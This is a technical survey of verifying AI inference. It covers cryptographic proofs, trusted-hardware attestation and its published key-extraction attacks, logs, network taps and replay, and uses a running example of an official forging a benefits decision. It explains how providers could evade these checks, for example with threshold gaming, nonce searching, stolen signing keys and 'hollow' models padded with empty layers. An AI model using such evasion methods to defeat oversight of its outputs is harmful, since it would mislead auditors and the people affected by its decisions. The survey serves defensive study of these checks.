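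The random challenge must come from outside the provider's control. If the provider derives the challenge from its own commitment, it can alter the false values slightly, see which chunks the new challenge selects, and repeat until the challenge misses the false ones. Lim and Yong measured each attempt at 12.5 milliseconds on GPT-2, a small older model. If eight of the 161 chunks are false, a sample of 20 catches the provider 66% of the time, so the provider would need about three attempts to evade detection.

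The prototype also isn't ready for use against a real adversary. Its proofs rely on public parameters, and whoever generates them may learn a secret that allows false proofs. The prototype generates these parameters on the machine running the test. It also doesn't hide the weights or intermediate values, so a proof may leak information about them.

A proof of every chunk still doesn't cover the whole stack. The prototype's digests omit items such as the tokenizer revision and decoding policy. Until a separate registry fixes their values, the official can still swap "approve" and "deny" in the tokenizer's table without invalidating the proof, because the proof covers only token numbers, not the words they map to.

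### A proof about a different model

Like Sable, most proof systems for language models prove statements about an integer version of the model, but an ordinary service runs the floating-point original. The proof applies to a customer's answer only if the integer version produced that answer.

Lim and Yong compared their integer version with the floating-point original at 334,705 positions in a standard text collection. Both versions ranked the same token as most likely at about 85% of positions, close to Solberg's 86.3% for a different model. If the disagreements were independent, only about 4% of 20-token greedy answers would be identical. The share may be higher because disagreements probably cluster where the model is unsure. Lim and Yong ran the original in 32-bit arithmetic within the same software, so a commercial service with a different engine and number format might match the integer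 version more or less often.

Suppose the benefits office serves the floating-point model, which outputs "deny", while the integer version would output "approve". The office cannot prove the answer it gave, but it can forge the record by changing the stored answer to "approve" and then produce a valid proof. Lim and Yong acknowledge that a proof of the integer model's run is not evidence that an earlier floating-point run took place.

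A provider can avoid the problem by serving the integer version, as Sable requires. Song argues that proving an integer version while serving the original has two further drawbacks. FlashProve, the most efficient proving system Song knows of, takes 71 to 93 times as long to prove a computation as an ordinary service takes to read the same text. And if some proofs fail because the two versions disagree, an outsider can learn something from each failure about values the provider meant to keep secret.

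### FlashProve-Next

FlashProve-Next keeps the floating-point model and proves that the engine's numbers are right to within rounding error. The engine saves the inputs and outputs of each operation as it runs. For a sampled operation, the proof system takes the saved inputs, works out the correct result, and checks that the saved output is within that operation's error limit. Because every check starts from the engine's saved inputs, rounding errors don't build up from layer to layer.

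The provider commits in advance to a configuration by publishing one short value, called model_id. The value fixes the whole configuration, including the weights in the format the provider actually uses, the tokenizer, templates, hidden prompts, sampling rule and stop rule. The provider can't change the hidden prompts without publishing a new model_id, even though customers can't read them. This is the broadest coverage in the table.

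The commitment leaves out the engine build and the GPU. Instead, the provider commits to limits on how much its hardware and software may round. Song describes the proof as showing that the provider holds a valid set of intermediate values, not that a particular chip computed them. A verifier therefore needs neither the original GPU nor a copy of the engine, but relies on the rounding limits being correct for the kernels in use.

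When an answer is disputed, the system's main weakness is the amount of false work allowed by default. The thresholds for computation (σ) and generated tokens (ρ) are both set to 0.5, so a provider can skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the generated tokens, in every response and stay within these limits.

The thresholds keep the number of samples manageable. If at least half of the computation is false, a random sample misses it with probability at most one half, and 105 samples all miss it with probability at most 2⁻¹⁰⁵. Song assumes that a provider might make 2⁶⁴ attempts over the life of the service, so its chance of ever succeeding is at most 2⁶⁴ × 2⁻¹⁰⁵ = 2⁻⁴¹, which is negligible. The system draws 105 samples from each of three pools, two for computation (reading the input and generating the output) and one for the generated tokens, for a total of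 315. Lowering both thresholds to 0.1 would require 2,073 samples and about 6.6 times as much proving work.

This design is sensible for catching a provider that wants to save money. Sending a request to a cheaper model makes all the computation false. In Song's measurements, quantising every matrix multiplication made 68% of the computation false by direct count, and 100% under the system's accounting rule, which also counts work that depends on a false step. A provider could mix in a cheaper model for 49% of the tokens, but it would have to keep both models loaded and would save less than half the cost.

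The benefits office's official wants to change a decision, not save money. Suppose the model writes 999 tokens of hidden reasoning and then "deny", and the official replaces the last word with "approve". Only one token in 1,000 is false, far below the 50% threshold. A sample of 105 tokens would include it only about 10% of the time, and the official could change a random value in the commitment and try again. If the whole output were "deny" and an end marker, changing one of the two tokens would reach the threshold, and the proof would almost certainly fail. Whether the system detects a changed decision therefore depends on how much the model writes before it decides.

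Song explicitly excludes from its guarantee small changes to the output and a provider that searches through its own nonces, which help determine the sampler's random numbers. The official could search this way for a genuine run that ends in "approve", and no threshold would help because every token would follow the rule. Sable's seed rule is stronger against this search.

A provider could also skip some computation and stay within the error limits. In long texts, many earlier tokens have so little influence on the next one that ignoring them changes the result by less than rounding does. Song tested this on Qwen3-4B, assuming the provider knew in advance which tokens to ignore. The provider could skip 6% to 15% of the computation with 4,000 tokens of context and 19% to 55% with 16,000 to 32,000, depending on which intermediate values the system recorded.

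Providers would have to accept some restrictions. The first version does not let users choose sampling settings and does not support top-k, which Qwen3 uses by default. The special sampling rule slowed generation by 4% to 7% in Song's test on a small model.

So far the evidence comes mostly from small models and from Song's own tests. None of about 3.8 million checks of honest computation across five models exceeded its error limit, and the prototype caught all 14 kinds of cheating in its test set. A proof for Qwen3-0.6B took 450 seconds on one GPU, with 153 samples and a weaker guarantee than the default. The test on Qwen3-4B used a reduced development setting, and one on a 30-billion-parameter model revealed the parts of the weights it checked. Song has not yet proved that the faster version of the system keeps the provider's secrets.

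## Trusted hardware: measuring the software that runs

Trusted hardware is meant to show which software filled in a receipt and which files the engine loaded. A chip hashes the software as it starts and signs the hash with a key that the machine's owner should not be able to read.

### Tying a digest to a run

With SEV-SNP, AMD's server processors can run a virtual machine (a whole computer simulated in software) in memory that the chip encrypts. Intel's equivalent is TDX, and its older system, SGX, protects a single program. All three are designed to keep out the host, meaning the server's owner and the software that manages its virtual machines.

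Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues (2025), in *Security and Privacy Assessment*, a review of a WhatsApp service by the security company NCC Group, explain how AMD's version produces evidence. A small separate processor inside the chip hashes the software that the host loads into the virtual machine at launch. This hash is the measurement. When a verifier sends a nonce, the chip can sign a report

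R = Signₖ(M, v, d), where d = H(nonce, public key).

Here k is the chip's signing key, M is the measurement and v is the version of the chip's firmware. The software inside the virtual machine generates its own key pair when it starts, and it can put any value it likes in the field d. The verifier makes four checks:

1. AMD's certificates confirm that k belongs to a genuine AMD chip.
2. The firmware version is recent enough.
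3. The field d matches the nonce the verifier just sent and the public key at the other end of the connection.
4. The measurement equals a reference value from someone other than the operator.

The third check ties the report to a live connection, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one. Only the client can rely on this check, because both ends of an encrypted connection hold the same session keys and either could have written the transcript. For an auditor to rely on the answer later, the measured software must also sign the answer with its private key, as in Tsyrulnikov's receipts.

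The second check depends on how AMD derives k. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, describe the process, which starts from a secret seed stored permanently in each chip. Slightly simplified, for one layer of firmware,

s₂₅₅ = seed, and sᵢ₋₁ = H(sᵢ).

Firmware version i gets a key that depends on sᵢ. If a flaw in version 20 exposes s₂₀, an attacker can compute s₁₉, s₁₈ and so on, but getting s₂₁ would require inverting the hash function. AMD issues a separate certificate for each version, so a verifier that requires version 21 can ignore keys stolen from version 20.

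### One chain from model files to signature

The measurement covers what the host loads at launch, but an engine reads the model's weights from disk afterwards. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells inference on trusted hardware, has published a design that brings the weights under the measurement. It works as follows:

1. Tinfoil's packaging tool downloads a model at one exact revision from Hugging Face, compares the files with Hugging Face's checksums and arranges them in a fixed layout.
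2. It packs the files into a read-only disk image.
3. It splits the image into 4-kilobyte blocks and builds a Merkle tree over them, which gives a 32-byte root.
4. The root goes into the kernel command line, the list of settings that the Linux kernel receives when it boots.
5. The chip measures the virtual machine at launch, including that command line.
6. Whenever vLLM reads a block of the image, the kernel hashes the block and follows the tree up to the root. If the result differs, vLLM gets an error instead of the data.

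The chip signs a measurement without ever hashing the weights. The measurement covers both the expected root hash and the kernel code that enforces it, so changing either one changes the measurement. Android phones have used the same kernel feature since 2013 to detect altered system files.

Tinfoil's design checks every read of the model files, which prevents a swap that a single signature check could miss. The host controls the disk, so it could present the genuine file during a single check and an altered one when vLLM loads the model.

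If the benefits office ran its model this way, the official could no longer swap "approve" and "deny" in the tokenizer's table unnoticed, because the image includes the model's configuration files as well as its weights. An auditor could download the same revision, run the packaging tool and compare the roots. With a private model, outsiders can confirm only that the root stays the same between sessions.

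All this comes from the vendor, though the packaging tool is open source. In Tinfoil's benchmarks, the tree added about 0.8% to the size of the image, as expected with a 32-byte digest for every 4,096 bytes. Loading a model from a fast drive took about 80% longer. The checks add no overhead after loading, because the kernel feature is not used once the weights are in GPU memory.

For the same reason, the Merkle root can't show what vLLM does with the weights. vLLM could quantise them while loading or use a chat template from somewhere else. The verifier has to rule these out by examining the rest of the measured software and its settings.

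### What escaped measurement at WhatsApp

WhatsApp's Private Processing shows in more detail what a deployed system can miss. When a user wants messages summarised, the system sends them to a Llama 3 8B model on Meta's servers, inside virtual machines that should keep even Meta from reading them. Bakos Lang and colleagues spent 115 person-days reviewing the system for the security company NCC Group. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes a second review, which another security company, Trail of Bits, carried out before the launch.

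The measurement covered the boot code, the kernel and the kernel's command line. A Merkle tree protected the system files. Meta also published digests of the application software, the model and the system prompts. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, signed the reference values, and the user's phone checked them. Bakos Lang and colleagues concluded that Meta couldn't swap the weights or alter the program that builds the prompt without the change being detectable.

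The gaps were in data that the host supplied while the machine started, and in checks that the phone did not make.

| Gap | What an attacker could have done | Meta's fix |
|---|---|---|
| Unmeasured environment variables (named settings that programs read when they start) | Load malicious code into the measured machine | Restrict the values to harmless characters and reject dangerous variables |
| Unmeasured ACPI tables, which describe the hardware to the operating system | Add fake devices that read and write protected memory | Verify the tables during boot, so that tampering changes the measurement |
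| Firmware version taken from the report without checking the certificate | Present old, vulnerable firmware as current | Compare the version with AMD's certificate |
| No expiry date for approved software | Keep running an old image with a known flaw | Reject approvals more than 90 days old |
| No nonce from the client | Steal one session's report and keys, then reuse them indefinitely | Include a random value from the client in every report |

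Bakos Lang and colleagues rated the first gap low-risk because the file held mainly network addresses, port numbers and job names. But Trail of Bits pointed out that one variable makes Linux load an extra library into a program, which a malicious insider could use to run their own code without invalidating the measurement.

Meta's fix for that gap prevents the attack but doesn't measure the variables. Bakos Lang and colleagues had recommended making the whole configuration verifiable, but Meta's network details change too often for that. Leaving an address or a port number unmeasured is reasonable, since neither should affect a summary. The fix would not be enough for a variable that selects the attention software or turns on batch invariance. An auditor who wants to replay an answer needs to know that variable's value, because it can be harmless in form and still change the numbers the model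 computes.

Launch options raise the same issue. If the measured image contains the full command that starts vLLM, the measurement covers any option that supplies a different chat template. But if the image reads its options from a file the host provides, the host can change the template without changing the measurement. Any file the software downloads after starting needs either a digest inside the image or a check like Tinfoil's.

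When an inference engine compiles kernels at run time, the measurement covers the compiler and the source code but not the resulting machine code. A trustworthy compiler in a measured machine should produce kernels that match their source. But many engines save compiled kernels to disk and reuse them. If that disk is outside the measured image, the host could replace a saved kernel with one that computes something else. Compiling the kernels in advance and including them in the image avoids this.

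The GPU needs separate evidence, because AMD's chip measures only the virtual machine it runs. NVIDIA's H100 can set up an encrypted channel to the virtual machine and attest to its identity, but Bakos Lang and colleagues note that NVIDIA has not publicly documented how this attestation works. NVIDIA's software performs the check and ultimately relies on NVIDIA's cloud service, so the verifier has to trust NVIDIA's assessment of the firmware that runs the model. The review also found that links between GPUs were unencrypted. Each of WhatsApp's models fitted on one GPU, but if a larger model were split across several, someone with physical access and special equipment might read or insert data on those links.

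By launch, Meta had fully resolved 16 of the 28 issues that Trail of Bits found and partly resolved four. The remaining eight were of low or informational severity. Meta shows the system prompts and model files only to reviewers who sign a confidentiality agreement, so a user knows that the prompt matches an approved digest but has to trust a reviewer about its contents.

### Attacks on the signing key

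The verifier's four checks all assume that only the chip can use k. Between 2025 and 2026, several research groups broke this assumption on AMD or Intel processors.

Some of the attacks place a small circuit board between the processor and its memory. Researchers at KU Leuven built one for less than 50 euros and called the attack Battering RAM. According to SecurityWeek, it breaks AMD's attestation on fully patched machines and requires only brief physical access. WireTap, by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, only observes memory traffic. Intel says the attacker builds a dictionary that matches encrypted values to their contents, which is possible because the memory encryption is deterministic. Both attacks can expose SGX's attestation keys.

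Those two attacks worked on DDR4, an older type of memory. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (October 2025) acknowledges that the WireTap researchers extended their method to processors with the newer DDR5. SecurityWeek reports that the TEE.fail attack also defeats GPU attestation, because NVIDIA's scheme relies on the processor's virtual machine as its anchor. Requiring signatures from both AMD and NVIDIA therefore gives less protection than two independent signatures would.

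Other attacks need only software. Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) of ETH Zurich redirected data inside AMD's chip while it was starting, which let them read and write protected memory and forge reports. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* reports that the attack, named Fabricked, succeeded every time. In November, The Hacker News (2026) reported another attack, Mior, which can forge the signed report if the attacker controls the server's BIOS and virtual-machine software, as a dishonest server owner does.

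AMD has fixed these software flaws with new firmware. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists fixes for the flaw behind Fabricked, some dated December 2025, and the minimum version that a verifier should require. The versioned keys let a verifier enforce that minimum and reject machines without the fix.

Shen and Qin bypassed the versioned keys on Milan, the first generation of AMD processors with SEV-SNP. They loaded old firmware with a known flaw, ran their own code on the security processor, and used a second weakness to extract the seed. An attacker with the seed can derive the signing key for every firmware version, including versions AMD hasn't released yet, so updating the machine afterwards doesn't help.

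AMD replied that it saw no need for action, because the attack starts from a flaw it had already disclosed. But with the stolen seed, the attack's second step extends the compromise from old versions to all versions. AMD also cannot revoke a single chip's certificate, according to Bakos Lang and colleagues, so a verifier can only refuse all Milan processors or keep its own list of chips it trusts.

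### What a stolen key can forge

Suppose the official at the benefits office extracts the key from one server. The official can then run an altered engine on an ordinary machine and use the extracted key to sign a report containing the genuine software's measurement, the verifier's nonce and a public key of the official's choosing. All four checks pass. The official can sign "approve", or any other text, with the matching private key, so the acceptance set of a verifier who relies on the hardware alone contains every possible output.

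The official wouldn't need to attack the office's server. According to heise online's *Writing Help*, Trail of Bits found that WhatsApp's attestation was not tied to Meta's machines, so someone could have imitated the service with a chip compromised elsewhere. Meta has since published the identities of its authorised machines in an outside log. This helps protect users from outsiders, but not from an operator whose own chips are listed.

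An attacker may not always need the stolen key to misdirect a client. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attacks in which the client checks a report from a genuine server but sends its data to a compromised machine. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented the attacks. WhatsApp's system was among those affected.

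Neither Intel nor AMD planned to release fixes for TEE.fail, according to SC Media. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, a reply to a report of another physical attack, says that attack falls outside the product's published threat model, the list of attacks it is meant to resist. A cloud customer who trusts the provider's building security may find this acceptable. But anyone checking whether a provider's output is genuine has to treat the provider as a possible attacker, and the provider has physical access to every machine. The benefits office, for example, could keep its server in its own basement.

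### Whether to trust the chip maker

In their 2025 study of model substitution, Cai and colleagues call trusted hardware the only currently viable way to get a strong guarantee. Song, who designed FlashProve-Next, objects to having to trust chip makers.

Cai and colleagues make a good case for trusted hardware on speed. Tinfoil's disk checks, for example, add delay only when the model loads. Statistical tests are easier to evade, and cryptographic proofs remain slow even for small models. Trusted hardware is therefore the only practical option for a customer who wants every answer from a large model covered.

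But the attacks published since that study support Song's objection, and a verifier also has to trust AMD. AMD puts the secret seed into each chip during production, and much of the design is secret. AMD also runs the service that supplies the certificate for any chip and firmware version. If that service works from stored copies of the seeds, anyone who controlled it could sign a report for any chip. A government checking a rival's declarations would be unlikely to accept that risk if the company were under the rival's jurisdiction.

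How well trusted hardware protects the verifier depends on whom the verifier suspects. A provider that quietly moves customers to a cheaper model can call it load balancing, but extracting a key from its own processors would be hard to explain as anything but fraud. Trusted hardware therefore probably deters ordinary cost-cutting, provided the verifier requires current firmware and checks the settings. It is much weaker against someone with physical access and a strong motive to forge even one record. A large provider could also find the attack worthwhile, because a single stolen key can sign reports for any number of ordinary machines.

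### Measured software can still give different answers

A measurement identifies a program but doesn't determine its output. A measured engine can draw a new seed for every request, autotune its kernels at start-up, or batch a request with whatever others arrive. Two runs of the same virtual machine on the same GPU can therefore produce "approve" and "deny", each with a valid report. Making the engine deterministic requires the techniques that EigenAI and Vosti use, which are separate from measuring the software.

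Replay has the opposite limitation. It can show that the claimed components give the recorded output, but it says nothing about which machine produced that output, or whether any machine did so at the time. The two kinds of evidence can therefore disagree:

| | Replay matches | Replay doesn't match |
|---|---|---|
| Valid hardware report and signed answer | The measured software produced the answer, and the recorded components reproduce it | Run-time state may be missing from the record, the host may have changed an unmeasured input, or someone may have stolen the key |
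| No valid hardware report | The claimed components give this answer, but any machine could have run them | Neither method supports the record |

A replay on the auditor's own machine doesn't depend on the chip's signing key. If the official forges a report for an "approve" that the model would not have given, an exact replay exposes the forgery, as long as the rest of the record is complete. A hardware report can also support an answer that nobody can replay, for example because the original type of GPU no longer exists.

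Trusted hardware can also make replay more reliable. No publisher can supply a reference value for run-time state such as the batch size. If the model was nearly undecided, the official could try different batch sizes until one gives "approve" and record that one. A measured engine could log its own batch sizes and seeds and sign them along with the answer. The official could then no longer choose which batch size to record, unless they also had the signing key.

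## What a fully covered record still does not show

If the benefits office's record covers every component, every digest matches a reference value, and the auditor's replay reproduces the recorded output bit for bit, the auditor has established only that the recorded stack turns this request into this output. Disputes are usually about something else, such as whether the office ran the model before it refused the application, or whether the answer was right.

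### Whether the run took place

An official could refuse an application by hand on 3 March, then run the model for the first time when the applicant appeals in June, get "deny" and date the record 3 March. A replay would match because the model does give that answer, but it would not show that the run came after the decision. Song argues that a provider saves nothing by computing a valid trace afterwards, since this takes at least as much computation as honest inference. That matters when a provider wants to cut costs, but this official would willingly do one extra run to support the refusal.

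Outside evidence can place the record between two dates. The office must have completed it on or after 3 March if it contains a nonce that the applicant issued that day, and by 4 March if an independent log received its digest then. The auditor needs both the nonce and the log entry, plus evidence of when the applicant issued the nonce. Lim and Yong point out that a timestamp on a random challenge doesn't show when the prover's commitment became binding.

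The two dates apply to the record and may not apply to the computation. With greedy decoding, the nonce has no effect on the output, so the office could have run the model in February. Sable's seed rule prevents this for sampled answers, because nobody can make the random draws before knowing the nonce. An official could also type "deny" without running the model and often match the answer it would have given. Long answers are much harder to guess, so a match on one is good evidence that someone ran the model before the log received the digest.

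A fully covered record still does not show who sent the request or who received the answer. The applicant's signature on the request would show who sent it, and a signed acknowledgement would show who received the answer.

### Requests that never reach the log

An append-only log accepts new entries but makes it detectable if anyone removes or alters old ones. Kamimura (2026), in *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT*, an individual's Internet-Draft, proposes using one to show that a service refuses harmful requests. The service logs each attempt before its safety check begins, then logs exactly one outcome, so that

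attempts = refusals + generated outputs + errors.

An attempt without an outcome is either unfinished or a sign that something is missing. But if the service receives 1,000 requests and leaves 30 out of the log, the auditor sees 970 attempts and 970 outcomes, so the counts match. They also match if someone deletes an attempt together with its outcome. An outside log would expose that deletion only if the pair had already reached it. The October 2026 revision withdrew an earlier statement that logging attempts first "prevents" selective logging.

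Kamimura adds that hardware attestation doesn't by itself prove that a service logged every request, since an operator can, for example, send some requests to a different machine. The log's operator could also show different versions of the log to different people, so verifiers should compare the signed summaries they receive. The draft lists no known outside implementations, and no court or regulator has accepted evidence in its format.

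An applicant with a signed answer that is missing from the log can prove that the log is incomplete, but nobody outside the office has a copy of the official's private attempts. If the model's weights are open, the official can try seeds on another computer until one produces the desired answer, then run only that seed through the logged service.

To find such runs, a verifier has to monitor the hardware. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose network taps on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. The taps hash the traffic and send the auditor only the hashes. The auditor can later pick any hash, and the operator must supply the matching data to a separate facility that replays the computation. If a fraction p of the records is false, k random challenges find at least one false record with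 probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If 0.1% of records are false, 3,200 random challenges have a 96% chance of finding at least one. If one record in a million is false, the chance falls to about 0.3%, so an auditor investigating a particular dispute should challenge the traffic from the relevant hour instead of sampling at random.

The design still needs empirical testing, and it assumes that the taps cover the only way out of the building. It is meant to stop the results of secret work from leaving, not to prevent the work. Taps closer to the chips would reveal more. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), they would be very difficult to add to individual chips and somewhat easier to add between servers, because the links between servers carry less data and have more open specifications.

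Another option is to account for all the computing. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that a developer could prove it had not trained a forbidden model by verifying all workloads and showing that they add up to the data centre's full capacity. This could expose a large secret training run, but one unlogged answer uses too little computing to leave a noticeable gap.

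### Who supplied the words

Suppose a newspaper receives a record in which the office's model outputs "Applicants over 60 should be refused." Every digest matches and the replay succeeds, so the output is genuine. But the full request reads "Repeat this sentence exactly: Applicants over 60 should be refused." A headline claiming that the model recommends refusing older applicants would therefore be false.

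A newspaper that gets only the sentence and a signed receipt can't tell whether an undisclosed part of the request led the model to write it. If a customer has *AEX* cover only the model's name and the temperature, the signature is valid but doesn't cover the messages. The customer can then present the answer as a reply to a neutral question, such as "How should the office treat older applicants?", and the signature still verifies. A reader therefore has to check what the signature covers and treat any undisclosed part of the request as a possible source of the quotation.

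With the full request and the weights, an auditor can measure how much the request contributed by comparing

p(y | x) / p(y | x₀),

where x is the actual request and x₀ is a neutral one. Suppose the sentence has eight tokens and the instruction to repeat it gives it a probability of 99%. If each token has a probability of 5% after the neutral question, the whole sentence has a probability of about 4 in 100 billion. The instruction made it about 25 billion times as likely. The result depends on the choice of neutral request, so the auditor should try several. A simpler test is to ask the model to repeat the opposite sentence. If it does, the original output shows only that the model repeats what it is told to repeat.

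An application's user can also elicit a sentence less openly, by inventing earlier assistant messages that lead the model towards it. This is possible because the application sends the whole conversation with each request. A complete record contains those messages but doesn't show that they are invented. Song's system links each turn to digests of the previous request and response, which would let a verifier trace an earlier reply to the turn that produced it.

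Someone can also try many seeds until one produces a rare answer, then quote only that run. An auditor can estimate how typical the answer is by repeating the request with new seeds. If none of 300 runs gives a similar answer, such answers probably occur in fewer than 1% of runs.

### A valid digest of a hollow model

Anyone can compare a digest with public weights and test what the model does, but a digest of private weights shows only that the provider hasn't changed them. Zero-knowledge proofs can show that an output follows from the committed weights without revealing them. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) shows how a provider using such proofs can commit to what looks like a large model while serving a small one.

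One version of the attack adds layers that do nothing. A layer in a typical language model computes a correction and adds it to its input:

x → x + F(x).

A layer that adds a correction to its input leaves the input unchanged if the relevant weights are all zero. A provider can therefore add six of these empty layers to a six-layer model and declare it a twelve-layer model. The provider can then skip the empty layers when serving customers and include them when making a proof.

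The other version makes the model look wider. It duplicates each internal list of numbers, so that (2, 5) becomes (2, 5, 2, 5), and arranges the weights so that the copies never mix. Layers normalise their inputs using the mean and standard deviation, which duplicating the list doesn't change. At the end, the model uses one copy or averages the two, so the token scores stay the same.

Gong and colleagues combined both versions on a small model with six layers and a width of 512, and declared it as having twelve layers and a width of 1,024. Times in the table are relative to the small model.

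| | Small model | Small model declared as large | Genuine large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the prompt | 1 | 1 | 2.4 |
| Generating each token | 1 | 1 | 3.1 |
| Making a proof | 1 | 4.81 | 4.74 |
| Checking a proof | 1 | 2.48 | 2.56 |
| Proof size (KB) | 45.6 | 88.3 | 88.3 |

The provider pays to serve the small model, but its proofs look like those of the large model. The test used 64-token prompts on a desktop computer, but the method relies on algebra that also holds for larger models. An older way of encoding word positions prevents the provider from widening the model, but not from adding empty layers.

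An exact replay wouldn't expose the empty layers either. Because those layers add zero, an auditor who ran all twelve would get the served output. Gong and colleagues exclude models with public weights and proofs tied to a public reference, since people can then see what they are getting.

Reviewers for the conference that accepted the paper doubted that providers would have much reason to exaggerate a model's size. Customers tend to judge a model by its answers, so they might notice a large exaggeration, and a small one might save the provider little. Gong and colleagues reply that even small savings add up across a large service, and that some pricing and governance schemes depend on declared size. They know of no company that sells such proofs in real time, so the attack is a concern for future services.

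None of the defences discussed is complete. A provider could prove that its weights aren't all zero, but this takes extra computation, and other wasteful arrangements would still pass. Auditors could send difficult prompts or switch off parts of the model to see whether the answers change. Trusted hardware could force the provider to run every layer, which would remove the savings, but the customer would still get the small model's answers. A customer who cares about quality would learn more from an independent benchmark of the committed weights.

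### False documents and unsafe models

A fully covered record does not show that a model is free of backdoors. If the publisher released the model with a backdoor, its digest matches the reference value and a replay reproduces the harmful output. The record still helps afterwards, because investigators know exactly which file to examine.

The model's inputs can also be wrong. Suppose the office's software looks up an applicant's income and a payroll service returns £42,000 instead of £24,000. The record covers the returned document, the model correctly applies the income limit, and the replay gives "deny" again, but the decision is still wrong. The payroll service's signature would show where the figure came from, but not that it was correct. Song explicitly leaves the truth of tool results outside the system's goals.

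Replaying software that uses tools raises a further problem because the tools' answers can change. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a system that by default replays stored model responses but sends tool calls to live services. If the payroll service has corrected its figure by June, the software will receive a different document.

*The Log is the Agent* (2026) avoids this by also storing tool responses. When the application repeats a request, the software finds the stored response by the request's digest. This tests whether the application behaves the same way given those responses, without rerunning the model or the tools. If the official had invented the £42,000 response, this replay would still accept it.

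A logged refusal is similarly limited because, according to Kamimura, it establishes that the service claimed to refuse and when, but not that refusing was correct.

### Who can check a closed model

An applicant can hire an expert to repeat the run if the model's weights are open, but otherwise has to rely on a proof, a trusted chip, or whoever the provider gives access to the model.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes rerunning selected work in a data centre that both sides trust. The centre would ideally report only whether the result matched. It could also confirm the model's architecture or benchmark scores, which would help against a hollow model. The main drawback is that the centre would need access to the developer's code, which, according to the paper, governments might one day consider as sensitive as the location of nuclear weapons.

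The two sides would also need computers that neither had tampered with. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey of chip manufacturing that concludes no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. In their network taps, each side uses its own equipment to watch the other's.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes AFTUNE, a system that lets the customer choose what to check without seeing the weights. The provider divides the model into blocks of layers and gives the customer digests of the values that pass between them. The customer later selects some blocks, and trusted hardware recomputes them. The check confirms that the stored values match the digests and that the computation was correct. It is still vulnerable to attacks on the hardware, and it can miss an error in an unselected block.

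### Whether the component list is complete

Even the people who build a system can be wrong about what it contains. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) reports an audit in which researchers checked their own description of software that screens requests for malicious instructions. They had described testing the same rule engine alone and within two larger configurations, but those configurations contained a different rule module. The configuration names, documentation and summary statistics did not reveal the discrepancy, and the researchers discovered it only by comparing outputs for individual requests.

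The rule in force for blocking requests also differed from the published one. It blocked some of the first 48 requests and none after that, so identical requests got different outcomes depending on when they arrived. A list of components that left out arrival order would have been incomplete, even if every file on it had a correct digest.

Some tests can reveal a missing input. *The Log is the Agent* has a strict mode that reruns the application, compares each event with the log, and stops at the first difference. A program that reads the current time fails this test but passes in a more permissive mode. *NovaFabric* guarantees identical model inputs only if the record includes every random value and environment setting the application reads. An auditor can look for missing inputs by running the stack without a network connection, with a fixed clock and only the listed files. If the software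 needs anything else, it will probably fail or give a different output.

One failed test can prove that a list of components is incomplete, but passing tests cover only the requests and conditions tested. A mathematical proof can cover all requests, but Vosti's proof covers only the engine and assumes that the hardware works as specified. The faulty memory that disrupted EigenAI's tests would violate that assumption, even if every component were listed and every digest were correct.
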